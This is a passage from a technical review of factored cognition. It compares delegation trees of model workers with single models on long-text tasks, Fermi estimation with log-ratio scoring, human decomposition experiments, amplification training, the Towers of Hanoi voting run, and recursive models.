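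Kimi K2 did better without the method, probably in part because Wang's inputs were short enough for a single reader to handle with little trouble. The logs he prints contain counts such as four abbreviations and three entities, which suggests that some lists had only a few dozen lines. Wang also found that a second level of delegation lowered both models' scores (to 33.7 and 55.0), but he ran only 20 questions once in each condition. On a hidden-needle task that both models solved perfectly without delegation, DeepSeek's score fell to 85% with one level and 70% with two, and the average time per question rose from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds. In one wrong answer, it gave the magic numbers of nuclear physics instead of the "magic numbers" in the text.

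The coding agents beat a method designed around calls to other models in two of the three comparisons, which is more awkward for factored cognition. A strong model that reads a file in portions and uses code to keep count may need no helpers for a task like OOLONG.

Sandlund's experiment, in which no worker could hold more than 8,000 tokens, comes closest to a strict test of bounded workers. He trained a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on artificial examples of good delegation, which showed it how to halve a text repeatedly when the order of the items doesn't matter and how to pass a running result from worker to worker when it does. On OOLONG lists of 40,000 tokens, the tree of workers scored 0.535, the untrained model with the full text scored 0.388, and GPT-5.4 with the full text scored 0.600. On lists of 80,000, 160,000 and 320,000 tokens, the tree scored 0.561, 0.464 and 0.470, and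 GPT-5.4 scored 0.539, 0.556 and 0.479.

Sandlund concludes that the small model is as strong as GPT-5.4 beyond 40,000 tokens. With 30 questions at each length, the margin of error on the difference is about 25 points, so the data are compatible with a tie or a large advantage for either model. The training also taught the model which kinds of split to use, so the result is evidence about carrying out a decomposition. Other researchers build the recursion into the model itself. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), the model opens a separate context for each subproblem.

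Pham and colleagues designed their new tasks so that a fixed plan is wasteful or fails. One input consists of 200 short Python programs, about 100,000 tokens in total, and the task is to find the five pairs of programs that always give the same output. Unlike a label in OOLONG-Pairs, a match can't be identified by a worker that looks at only one program. Checking all 19,900 pairs would take a lot of computation, so a good solver first groups the programs by purpose and then compares those within each group. Each correct program has near-copies that behave slightly differently, for example by counting values greater than a target instead of values greater than or equal to it.

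GPT-5.6 Sol with the full text found exactly the five correct pairs in 44% of cases. The recursive method did so in 2%, at ten times the cost. The all-or-nothing scoring exaggerates this gap. If a system finds each pair independently, a 44% chance of finding all five corresponds to 85% per pair, and a 2% chance corresponds to 46% per pair. But the recursive method still clearly did worse on this task. On another of their tasks, finding the 15 memos out of 700 that contradict the rest, it scored 92%, against 44% for the model with the full text. A coding agent scored 100% for less than a tenth of the recursive method's cost.

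## Estimating unknown quantities and scoring by orders of magnitude

The question of how many cells are in a *Paedophryne amauensis* frog comes with no text to divide, unlike a question about an OOLONG list. Questions like this are called Fermi problems, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who was famous for making good estimates from very little data.

Ought's list also includes questions about how much all the world's beards weigh and how long people would have breathable air if plants stopped making oxygen. In the frog tree, suppose one worker estimates the frog's volume at 60 cubic millimetres and another estimates a cell's volume at a millionth of a cubic millimetre. The root worker divides the first by the second and answers 60 million. To find out whether splitting the question helped, an experimenter needs a reference value and a way to score answers that won't match it exactly.

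### Measuring error in powers of ten

Estimates are usually scored by the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the answer and the true value. If the true number is 60 million, answers of 600 million and 6 million are both wrong by a factor of ten, so both are off by 1, or one order of magnitude. Subtraction is a poor way to score them because it puts the first answer off by 540 million and the second by only 54 million. A factor of two is about 0.3 orders of magnitude, and a factor of three is about 0.5.

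Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?* (EMNLP is a conference on language processing), collected 928 Fermi problems from websites, quizzes and science Olympiads. Olympiad contestants get full points for the right order of magnitude and lose a third for each order they are off. Kalyan and colleagues turned this rule into a continuous score, where A′ is the answer and A the reference value:

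fp_score = max(0, 1 − ⅓ × |log₁₀(A′ / A)|)

One of their questions is how many litres of water a school uses each week. The reference value is 65,016 litres, which assumes 516 students who each use 18 litres a day, seven days a week. An answer of 30,000 litres is off by 0.34 orders of magnitude and scores 0.89. An answer of one million litres is about 15 times too high, or 1.19 orders of magnitude, and still scores 0.60. An answer wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more scores 0.

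Bad splits can still earn substantial credit under this score. Kalyan and colleagues' model had to estimate how many punctuation marks are in a book. The reference solution multiplies 5,000 sentences by 3 marks per sentence to get 15,000. The model divided 5,000 by 0.005, which makes no sense, and got one million, but its answer scores 0.39. Replying "1,000" to every question scores 0.22 on average, so that is the baseline a tree has to beat.

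### When splitting improves an estimate

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so errors in the factors add up on this scale. If they are independent, some are too high and others too low, and they partly cancel. The typical error of the product is then the square root of the sum of the squares:

total error = √(s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the typical errors of the factors, in orders of magnitude. Dividing by a factor affects the total error in the same way as multiplying by it, because squaring the error removes the minus sign.

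Suppose a direct guess is typically off by 1.0. With three factors each off by 0.3, the total error is √(3 × 0.09) ≈ 0.52, so splitting roughly halves the error. With five factors each off by 0.5, the total error is √(5 × 0.25) ≈ 1.12, which is worse than the direct guess. The last column of the table shows how accurate each factor has to be for the split to match the direct guess.

| Factors | Total error if each is off by 0.3 | Total error if each is off by 0.5 | Break-even error per factor |
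|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.71 (a factor of 5.1) |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.58 (a factor of 3.8) |
| 5 | 0.67 | 1.12 | 0.45 (a factor of 2.8) |
| 10 | 0.95 | 1.58 | 0.32 (a factor of 2.1) |

Splitting therefore helps when people know much more about the parts than about the whole. Each extra factor reduces the benefit, unless it makes the others much easier to estimate. The formula assumes that the split is right. Forgetting a factor of ten shifts the answer by a full order of magnitude, however good the other estimates are.

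The argument changes if the errors aren't independent. If three factors are all 0.3 orders of magnitude too high, their product is 0.9 too high, almost as bad as the direct guess. If only half of each factor's squared error comes from a bias all three share, the total error is √(3 × 0.045 + 9 × 0.045) ≈ 0.73. Five factors that are all 0.5 too high give a product that is 2.5 too high. The shared part of the error grows in proportion to the number of factors, while the independent part grows only with its square root.

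A shared bias can cancel out in a quotient. If people overestimate all small volumes by the same factor, they will overestimate the volumes of the frog and its cells alike, and their estimate of the number of cells will still be right.

### Tobacco, film and postcards

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, tested decomposition on 151 students at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania. They chose five questions whose answers they had from almanacs, a company's annual reports and similar sources. In each class, about half of the students got the questions whole and the rest got them in parts. Two of the researchers and another professor had split the questions into parts without knowing the true answers.

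The question about the number of American families in 1970 had two parts, the population and the average family size. The question about the pounds of tobacco produced in the United States in 1969 had 14 parts. Students estimated the population, the shares of people who smoked cigarettes, pipes or cigars or chewed tobacco, how much of each product its users consumed per day, how much of each product makes a pound, and what share of the tobacco was exported.

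The researchers divided the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller, so that 1 is perfect and 10 means wrong by a factor of ten. These are the medians for the two groups of about 50 students who got all five questions:

| Question | Number of parts | Group 2, direct | Group 2, split | Group 3, direct | Group 3, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Families in the US | 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
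| High-school dropouts | 4 | 5.4 | 2.3 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Packs of Polaroid colour film | 6 | 10.2 | 7.0 | 5.1 | 2.7 |
| Pounds of tobacco | 14 | 18.0 | 7.4 | 9.0 | 5.7 |
| Postcards sent to a contest | 4 | 831.3 | 147.8 | 351.0 | 184.7 |

The first group got only the middle three questions, and its median for tobacco fell from 103.2 to 2.1. Across all groups, splitting was significantly better in nine of the 13 comparisons and worse in one. It also prevented many very large errors. For tobacco, 64% of the direct estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the split ones.

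The size of the gain is much less certain than its direction. The median direct estimate for tobacco was wrong by a factor of 103 in one group, 18 in another and 9 in the third, and each median comes from only about 25 students.

The question about families fits the error formula. Students who guessed directly were typically within a factor of 1.3, or 0.11 orders of magnitude. To beat that with two parts, they would have needed to estimate each part to within a factor of about 1.2. The tobacco question is an apparent exception to the rule that many parts are bad, because it adds up four kinds of tobacco instead of multiplying all its parts together. If most tobacco goes into cigarettes, a wild guess about chewing tobacco hardly affects the total.

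MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) studied when splitting helps. They reanalysed two published studies and found that it improved accuracy on nine problems with extreme and uncertain values, but not on six others. They then ran new experiments on 10 problems, in which 280 people made 1,078 estimates, and again found the gain where the values were extreme and uncertain. The formula predicts this if people's direct guesses are worst for such quantities but their estimates of the parts don't have the same weakness.

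One limit of these studies for factored cognition is that each student estimated all the parts, so nobody tested whether separate workers could estimate them without knowing the question. Another is that the researchers supplied the splits. Armstrong and colleagues did find that 11 students who split two problems themselves did worse on both than 11 who got the researchers' splits, but the sample was far too small for the difference to be significant.

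### Groups that split a question together

Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2026), in *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, had groups of four discuss estimation questions in online chatrooms. One group estimated the number of steps in the internal staircase of the Buenos Aires Obelisk by comparing the Obelisk to a 20-floor building and settling on 15 steps per floor. That made 300, which someone thought was too many, and the group agreed on 250. The true number is 206.

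In the first experiment, 125 groups discussed the questions as they liked. Ten raters judged from each conversation how much the group split the problem and how much it merely pooled its members' first guesses. Groups that split the problem more had smaller errors, but the correlation was only −0.20, so splitting accounts for about 4% of the variation in error. These groups hadn't started with better guesses.

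The second experiment is better evidence, because Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues assigned the strategy at random. They showed half of the 60 groups a video with instructions to split the problem, and the other half a video with instructions to share and combine their first guesses. The groups told to split the problem had smaller errors. The effect was modest, at about a quarter of a standard deviation, and just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04), but the researchers had registered the prediction in advance.

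In the third experiment, 80 people split the problems in groups of four and 80 did so alone. Both sets of people reduced their errors, the groups by more. But group members also heard three other people's ideas, which could have helped them with any method, so the experiment doesn't show that splitting itself works better when several people do it.

None of the groups resembles a decomposition tree, because everyone saw the whole question and the whole conversation. The person who thought 300 steps was too many was picturing the entire Obelisk. A worker given only the question "How many steps are there per floor?" couldn't have made this correction, although the worker at the root could have.

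### From GPT-2 to the models of 2026

Ought trained GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, on splits that people had written. On questions it hadn't seen, its steps matched the human ones 15% of the time. Even this required examples in a rigid format, with one line for each part and one for the formula that combines them. Ought regarded the result as weak evidence that the approach was promising. Matching the human steps was a strict measure, because most questions have more than one good split. For example, Kalyan and colleagues point out that the number of dump trucks needed to empty Mount Everest can be estimated from the mountain's volume, or from the number needed for Mount Rainier and the number of Rainiers that would fit into Everest.

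Kalyan and colleagues tested T5, a language model from Google, in 2021. With only the question, it scored at most 0.13 answering directly and 0.08 writing out a calculation for a program to run, both below the 0.22 for always replying "1,000". When also given exactly the facts used in the reference solution, the version trained on real questions scored 0.18 directly and 0.36 with a written calculation. Writing out a calculation helped only when the values of the parts were good, as the error formula would suggest. Part of the difference, though, is that nearly half of the calculations written without facts didn't run and so scored zero.

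Liu, Rabat Villarreal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task*, gave the test questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B without any facts. The models scored between 0.40 and 0.50, far better than T5 but still low. They did better on clearly worded questions than on vague or unusual ones, by as much as 0.50 to 0.35 for GPT-3.5.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) ran the most detailed test so far, in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation*. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 of the questions from 15 open models, and split each answer's error into a shared part, which is the model's average error on that question, and a remainder that varies from answer to answer. Averaging more of a model's answers can't remove the shared part, which made up 90.6% of the variance for the typical model.

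The consequence for a team follows from the formula for the number of independent answers that N answers are worth:

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × 0.906)

For N = 30, this gives 30 ÷ 27.3 ≈ 1.1. In the experiment, combining thirty answers reduced the error by only 1.7% for the typical model. If the answers had been independent and unbiased on each question, the error would have fallen by 74% to 79%. Letting the copies discuss the question made them agree but did not change the shared error. Teams of five different models did 6.6% better than the average single-model team, but no mixture did significantly better than the best single model.

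Unlike the workers in a tree, these teams all answered the same question. The result does show that giving each node to several copies of one model and averaging their answers would barely help here, although Ought found this necessary with people. It doesn't show whether errors in different factors go in the same direction. They may sometimes do so, since all 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the turning point typically near two million.

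A model that followed the typical trend would estimate a quantity of 10¹² about two orders of magnitude too low. If it split the quantity into two factors of a million each, its estimate would be almost exactly right. But if it estimated a quantity of a million, it would be almost right directly and 2.4 orders too high after splitting it into two factors of a thousand. This resembles the finding that splitting helps people estimate extreme values. The illustration is rough because the trend explains about a sixth of the shared error and comes from hard questions, while a good split produces factors that the model knows well.

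Fortuna and Bertalanič also tested ways of making the models split an estimate into factors. In six models, a prompt that asked for a chain of factors reduced the average error by 0.20 orders of magnitude compared with a plainer prompt. But the two prompts also differed in other ways, and both made the models state their answer before their reasoning. Because the models' thinking modes were switched off, they could not write down the factors first.

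In another version, the models had to list the factors first, and a calculator multiplied them. This made the error 0.54 orders of magnitude larger, and the share of answers wrong by more than a factor of 100 rose from 51.5% to 66.9%. A calculator doesn't help when the factors are wrong, and the product of several wrong factors can be much further from the truth than a single wrong guess. The models were small by the standards of 2026, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest ones.

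A tree could also assign more workers to the most uncertain factor, but only if the workers can judge how uncertain their estimates are. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked small commercial models for ranges that should contain the true answer 99% of the time, but the ranges contained it only about 65% of the time. When GPT-4o-mini was asked for 90% ranges, they contained the answer 63% of the time, so its stated confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy. Probability forecasts of future events raise the same problem and have their own scoring rules.

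### Answers that are already written down

Kalyan and colleagues took their questions from public sources, including a Reddit forum on estimation, so a worker who can search the web may find the answer to the root question, and a model may remember it from training. The questions come with no text that the experimenter could remove to check for this, so the direct answer of the same model, with the same limit, serves as both the question-only check and the single-worker baseline. A reasoning model can work through the whole tree by itself before it answers, so the limit has to cover the reasoning as well as the answer.

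One solution is to ask about combinations that nobody has published. *Reasoning in language models, and stochastic Fermi estimation*, an undated blog post, describes questions made from templates and public data, such as how many polar bears fit in a line between Nashville and New York. Kalyan and colleagues built 10,000 questions in a similar way from 12 templates and a table of about 500 objects. One example is how many Olympic pools fit in the Lincoln Memorial Reflecting Pool.

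The disadvantage of templates is that they reveal how to split the question. T5 scored a perfect 1.00 on the artificial questions when it was also given the necessary facts, but a model trained only on these questions scored 0.14 on the real ones. Testing whether workers can find a split requires questions written one at a time, and statistics published after the model's training are then a safer source of answers.

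### Reference values that are also estimates

Nobody has counted the cells in the frog *Paedophryne amauensis*, and the figure of 65,016 litres of water is only as accurate as the guesses of 18 litres and 516 students behind it. Kalyan and colleagues warn that their supporting facts aren't always accurate. If the reference value comes from splitting the question into parts, an experiment also favours trees that split it the same way.

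Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 29 of the 529 reference values as suspect because the models agreed with each other but not with the reference. Four of these questions had answers that could be checked independently, and the models were right on all four. Most of the others were badly posed. This method misses wrong reference values when the models make the same error or disagree with each other.

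Epstein and colleagues used 1,000 Science Olympiad questions with an answer key that gives only powers of ten. For the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania, the key gives 10¹³. The state covers about 119,000 square kilometres, and each penny in a square grid takes up about 3.6 square centimetres, so it would take about 3 × 10¹⁴ pennies. Scored against this key with Kalyan and colleagues' method, a correct answer would lose almost half its points.

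Even a correct key of this kind causes scoring errors, because it keeps only the exponent. If the true value is 900,000 and the key lists 10⁵, an exactly correct answer is marked as 0.95 orders of magnitude off and scores 0.68. An experimenter who wants to measure a gain of a few tenths of an order needs a key that gives the full number.

Questions about things that somebody has counted avoid most of these problems. Four of Armstrong and colleagues' five answers came from almanacs, official statistics and company reports. The fifth, 66.5 million postcards in a contest for Philadelphia high schools, came from the radio station that ran the contest. If the area had five million people and 7% of them were in high school, students would have had to write an average of about 190 cards each by hand. The estimates from students in the experiment were far from 66.5 million even with the question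 split into parts, but an inaccurate reference value may explain some of the gap.

### Trees with only two branches

The reference solutions for Kalyan and colleagues' real questions typically have two subquestions, and only 176 of the 928 go deeper, with up to ten. Trees this small are a weak test of whether information survives many handovers. Longer chains of factors don't solve the problem, because ten factors that are each off by 0.3 give a total error of 0.95, and the tree would lose its advantage even if every handover worked perfectly.

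Deeper trees need parts that workers know or can look up almost exactly. An experimenter could ask for a published total, such as a country's tobacco production, and let workers look up facts about the parts but not the total. The total is the sum of the amounts of each kind of tobacco, and each amount has its own chain of factors, so the tree can grow wide without the errors growing as fast as they do in one long product.

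To find out whether a failure comes from the way a question was split or from the values given to its parts, the experimenter can give the same questions to workers in three conditions: answering directly, using a split written by someone else, and making their own split. In a fourth condition, the experimenter can supply the exact values of the parts, as Kalyan and colleagues did, so that only the split can be wrong.

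## Mathematics and puzzles with exact answers

The best answer to the question about the frog is a rough estimate, and nobody can say exactly how far off it is. A program can often compute the exact answer to a mathematical problem or puzzle, so an experimenter can see at once whether a tree succeeded. The tree's contribution is harder to see, because in most of these experiments the researchers also chose how to split the problem.

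### Learning algorithms from their parts

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, trained a small model on five tasks. In each one, the model got a table of facts and had to answer questions about it:

- Shuffles: the table lists where one shuffle sends each of 64 cards. Where is a given card after up to 63 identical shuffles?
- Definitions: the table defines 64 variables, most of them in terms of two others. What is the value of one of them?
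- Patterns: the table gives a number for each string of six binary digits. What do the numbers add up to for all strings that fit 0??1??, where a question mark can be 0 or 1?
- Routes: the table lists 128 one-way links between 64 points. How many links lead from one point to another?
- Labels: the table describes several separate networks, each with one labelled point. What is the label in the network that contains a given point?

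A program took the place of the human expert. It could look up single facts but never saw the whole table, and it split each question into easier ones for the model. To find where card 5 ends up after 13 shuffles, for example, the program asks the model where card 5 is after 6 shuffles. If the answer is position 40, it asks where a card that starts at position 40 is after 6 shuffles. It then looks up where one further shuffle sends that card.

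The model learned from the answers this process produced. At first it answered at random, so the process got right only the questions that the program could settle with a few look-ups. Once the model had learned these, it could give useful subanswers for slightly harder questions, then learn those, and so on.

Fully splitting the question about 13 shuffles takes 13 look-ups, as many as following the card through each shuffle, so it saves no work. The gain comes from training, because two questions are enough once the model can answer for 6 shuffles directly.

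Christiano and colleagues compared this with training the same kind of model on the correct answers, which serves as the full-information ceiling. The model that learned from splits solved all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown. It needed about twice as much computation per question, but the program had to demonstrate only 6,000 to 24,000 splits per task, while the other model needed tens of millions of correct answers. Accuracy fell slightly from one level to the next because each answer depends on several from the level below, but the model could still learn.

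The experiment shows that a model can learn to solve whole problems from a teacher who can only split them. It doesn't test whether people can split the problems they care about, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge. Even some of the toy tasks need a complicated split. To find a route, the program queries the model for the next stop, gets a second candidate either from the model or at random, and keeps whichever is closer to the destination.

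For real tasks, they argue instead that the work can be split, even if inefficiently. Someone comparing two designs for a public transit system could ask separately about usefulness, cost and risks. Even if ten copies of the model working together do only 10% better than one, the model can still learn from them.

### Ten minutes per programmer

In Ought's Relay experiment in autumn 2018, people had to work out for themselves how to split up each puzzle. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website that checks answers automatically. One of the simpler ones is to find the number of ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player had ten minutes with a shared page of notes and a shared program, then passed both on to someone new.

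Lack of time probably explains part of the low success rate of 4 puzzles out of 40. The 103 volunteers spent a total of 48 hours, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, while one of them working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. Fifteen puzzles got five turns or fewer. Many chains therefore stopped around when a single programmer might still have been working.

The longest chain had 41 players and failed because of a single wrong line of code, which nobody found. The website could show that the final number was wrong but not which line caused the error, and ten minutes was too short to search a large program. On another puzzle the players came within 0.00000001 of the answer, which still counts as unsolved, though the scoring rules for estimates would have given them full marks.

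One player recalled spending his whole turn reading a ten-page document. He made the most progress when somebody had left him a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Each node in a decomposition tree should be self-contained in the same way, but somebody who understands the puzzle has to define the task first, and in a relay that person also has only ten minutes.

### A word problem as a tree

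Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, proposed training a model on school mathematics by the same method as Christiano and colleagues. They offered this as a project for others and weren't working on it themselves. In their example, the task is to find the derivative of f(x) = x·g(x) + 3x³ at x = 1, where g(y) = y − 2. One worker rewrites f as 3x³ + x² − 2x, another differentiates this to get 9x² + 2x − 2, and another substitutes x = 1 and gets 9. Only the worker at the root needs to know the original question.

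This split practically follows from the wording. The same can't be said of another problem that they quote, from a set of computer-generated school problems. Someone picks three letters from "qqqkkklkqkkk" without putting any back. What is the probability of getting q, q and l, in that order? A tree could solve it like this:

- Root: what is the probability of q, then q, then l?
  - What is the chance that the first letter is a q? There are 4 among 12 letters, so 4/12.
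  - If one q is gone, what is the chance that the next letter is a q? 3/11.
  - If two q's are gone, what is the chance that the next letter is the l? 1/10.
- The worker at the root multiplies these and gets 12/1,320, or 1/110.

The workers at the bottom only have to count. The worker at the root has to know to multiply the chances and to state in each subquestion which letters are already gone. If the root worker leaves this out, the others will correctly answer the questions they were given with 4/12, 4/12 and 1/12, and the product will be 1/108. The exact answer key reveals this error, which is less than a hundredth of an order of magnitude on the scale for estimates.

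Someone who can write these three subquestions could also do the arithmetic in about a minute. The hard part of this problem is choosing the split, which one worker does alone. A tree helps only if the remaining work is too much for that worker, as in a very long calculation.

Evans and colleagues said the main question for their project was how to produce splits. They considered having human experts write them, although the way people usually solve problems probably isn't the way that would help a model most. They also considered using an algorithm. The program that generated the school problems builds the harder ones by joining simple pieces, so running it backwards gives a split. For example, one problem defines j as −5 − 28 and asks whether j/6 × (−14) is composite. It splits into a calculation, which gives 77, and a question about whether 77 is composite. This method only works for problems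 built from such pieces.

Researchers hoped that splitting problems into subproblems would help most with problems larger than those in training. An ordinary model trained on correct answers got 76% of the school problems right, but only 50% when the numbers or expressions went beyond those in training. A tree of subproblems can always break up a large multiplication, for example by turning 384 × 19 into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19.

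### When one model can solve the problems

For several years, researchers tested step-by-step reasoning methods on two sets of problems from 2021. GSM8K has about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps, and MATH has 12,500 competition problems. Neither is still useful for testing decomposition, because a single current model solves nearly all of the problems, leaving little room for decomposition to improve the results.

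Harder problems lasted only a little longer. At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems, which is the standard for a gold medal. In the same month, Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest set of research-level problems, and the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI (September 2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

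Even exact answers can be wrong. Epoch AI's correction in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

To get headroom in mathematics today, an experimenter has to limit how much each worker can read and write or make the task very long. One way to lengthen the task is to chain problems together, so that the answer to each is a number in the next. A model that gets 98% of single problems right will get through a chain of 50 without a mistake only 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). Giving each problem to a separate worker doesn't change this figure unless the workers make fewer mistakes on short inputs. But if three workers solve each problem and the majority wins, the chance of a wrong link falls from 2% to about 0.12%, and the whole chain succeeds 94% of the time, provided that their mistakes are independent. However, as with the lines of an OOLONG list, the layout makes it obvious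 how to split the task.

### A million moves without a mistake

The Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten disks need 1,023 moves and twenty need 1,048,575. Language models did well with up to five or six disks, but with more disks their success rate dropped to zero.

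Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with twenty disks by giving each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before it answers. Each call received the current position, the previous move and a description of the strategy, and had to return the next move and the resulting position.

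Without some way to correct mistakes, this would have been hopeless. If a worker makes a mistake in one move out of 1,000, the chance of a perfect run is 0.999 multiplied by itself a million times, which is less than 1 in 10⁴⁵⁰. The system therefore asked several workers for each move and stopped when one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers are the same, the vote picks the right move with probability

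1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

Each additional vote that the system requires makes a wrong decision about 1,000 times less likely when workers err once in 1,000 moves, but only 9 times less likely when they err once in ten. These are the chances of a perfect run with twenty disks:

| Lead required (k) | Errors in 0.1% of moves | Errors in 1% of moves | Errors in 10% of moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
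| 2 | 35% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 34% | about 0 |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 98.9% | about 0 |
| 8 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 97.6% |

Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and the run finished with no mistakes. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so even a much longer puzzle wouldn't take much more computation per move.

Small pieces matter because votes have to agree exactly. If each worker made 1,000 moves at a time, with an error in 0.1% of them, only 37% of the answers would be entirely right. With 10,000 moves, about one in 22,000 would be entirely right, and the system would have to generate a huge number of useless answers before any two matched.

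The formula assumes that workers err independently. In a trial that ran 10,000 randomly chosen moves twice, no move was wrong both times. In the full run, however, the first two workers were both wrong about the same move more often than independent errors would explain, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. The system reduced these shared errors by discarding answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since a worker that writes that much about a simple move is usually confused. On the Fermi problems, by contrast, copies of one model shared most of their error, and averaging barely helped. A wrong move in a puzzle with a known strategy is a slip, whereas a bad estimate tends to reflect a false belief that every copy holds.

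Meyerson and colleagues call the result a "multi-agent advantage", meaning a solution that no single system could have reached, but this is true only under their rules. As they acknowledge, a model that can run code would write a short program for the puzzle, so the limit on the single worker is as artificial as the reading limit on QuALITY. They also put the strategy into every prompt to separate carrying out a plan from finding one. They call the automatic discovery of good splits "an orthogonal open question".

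Because the strategy allows only one right move in each position, the team could also use the exact answer key to test models on random moves beforehand and work out the cost of the full run. *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving For Robust Long Horizon Tasks* (2025) uses a looser rule, which accepts any sequence of legal moves that ends with the disks on the last peg. This is fairer to a system that finds its own strategy, but it doesn't detect when a worker makes a legal move in the wrong direction, so a system could move disks back and forth forever without making an error under this rule.

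### Every computation has a split

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) proves that every computable problem has a recursive decomposition. The paper's recursive model can open a fresh context for a subproblem, solve it there and pass only the answer back, and it can nest these contexts to any depth. It doesn't need a program to hold the input, unlike the recursive language models that researchers have tried on long texts.

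The proof begins with an ordinary algorithm that solves the problem step by step on a strip of memory cells. To find what cell 40 contains after step 1,000,000, you ask what a few neighbouring cells contained after step 999,999, since its contents depend only on theirs. You repeat this until you reach the start, where the cells contain the input. Apart from the input, each context only has to hold a step number and a cell number, which take about 20 bits each in a computation of a million steps. A model that writes everything into one text needs a context about as long as the whole computation.

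The proof shows that a suitable model exists, but not that training will produce it or that a worker can find a useful split. The proof also requires an algorithm, and nobody has one for deciding which career to pursue. For an unproved theorem, there is an algorithm that tries every possible proof in order of length, but splitting it up gives a tree as large as the whole search. The subquestions are all about the contents of memory cells, so they don't help anyone understand the problem.

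The tree can also become very large. If every question leads to three others, there are 59,049 questions after ten steps and about 3.5 billion after twenty, unless the workers share a record of earlier answers. Yang and colleagues mention this but leave such a record out of their basic model. Their theorem also requires a context long enough for the input, so it doesn't cover workers who can read only a small part of the question.

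They also show that if the number of levels in a tree is fixed in advance, a recursive model can solve no more than a single model that keeps summarizing its notes to save space. Recursion adds power only when the depth can grow with the problem. Most of the trees in earlier sections had one to three levels, but this result is about what is possible in principle and doesn't show that shallow trees are useless in practice.

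### Logic puzzles and small boards

Yang and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks that split naturally into smaller ones. One was satisfiability, which means deciding whether a list of variables can be set to true or false so that a list of conditions is met. The model picks a variable, sets it to true and calls a fresh copy of itself to check whether the remaining variables can be set to meet the conditions. If they can't, it tries false. Every copy also receives the original puzzle.

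A model with three billion parameters, trained on worked examples of this search for easy and medium puzzles only, got 98% of easy puzzles right, 95% of medium ones and 64% of hard ones, where guessing gives 50%. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 88% on easy puzzles, 65% on medium and 51% on hard. The larger model had no training on these puzzles, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from splitting. A solver who knew the answers to only 28% of the hard puzzles and guessed the rest would also be expected to score 64%.

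The test on the game of Go is better controlled. On a board of four by four points, the question is whether the player to move can force a win. She can if some move leads to a position in which her opponent loses, so the question splits into questions about the next positions. The researchers trained three small models of the same size on the same worked searches. One kept the whole search in a single text, another could erase parts of its text and replace them with summaries, and the recursive one used a fresh context for each position. These are the results in per cent:

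| Measure | Single text | Text with summaries | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole search correct | 73.4 | 71.0 | 91.8 |
| Whole search correct, searches longer than in training | 1.0 | 5.6 | 38.5 |
| Final answer correct | 96.9 | 96.5 | 99.2 |
| Final answer correct and backed by a valid search | 81.6 | 90.6 | 96.9 |

The recursive model's advantage is largest on long searches, where the other two almost always fail. A later paper by the same group, *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, offers an explanation. In one of its examples, a model has to double 2, square the result and add 1, keeping only the last digit, which gives 7. A model that is given the whole text of such calculations can learn accidental patterns. If an earlier result happens to equal the final answer in most of the training examples, the model may learn to copy that result, which works only until the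 examples change. A model that is given only the current subproblem can't learn this pattern, because the earlier result isn't there. The paper reports that the ordinary model catches up on problems like those in training once it has enough examples, but breaks down on problems that are only modestly longer.

This is one of the clearest reasons, apart from saving space, to think limiting what a worker sees could help. It applies when the experimenter knows which information a subproblem needs. But a worker who can't see the rest of the text also can't notice when the subproblem makes no sense.

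### Checking a number and checking a proof

Judged only by final answers, the three Go models seem almost equally good, at 96% to 99% correct. But about 15% of the single-text model's answers were right without a valid search behind them. With only two possible answers and a small board, a model can find the right one by a shortcut. Lucky guesses are much rarer when the answer is a number, but a wrong method can still produce the right number. When the number is wrong, nobody can tell from it which step failed, which was the problem in the relay with 41 programmers.

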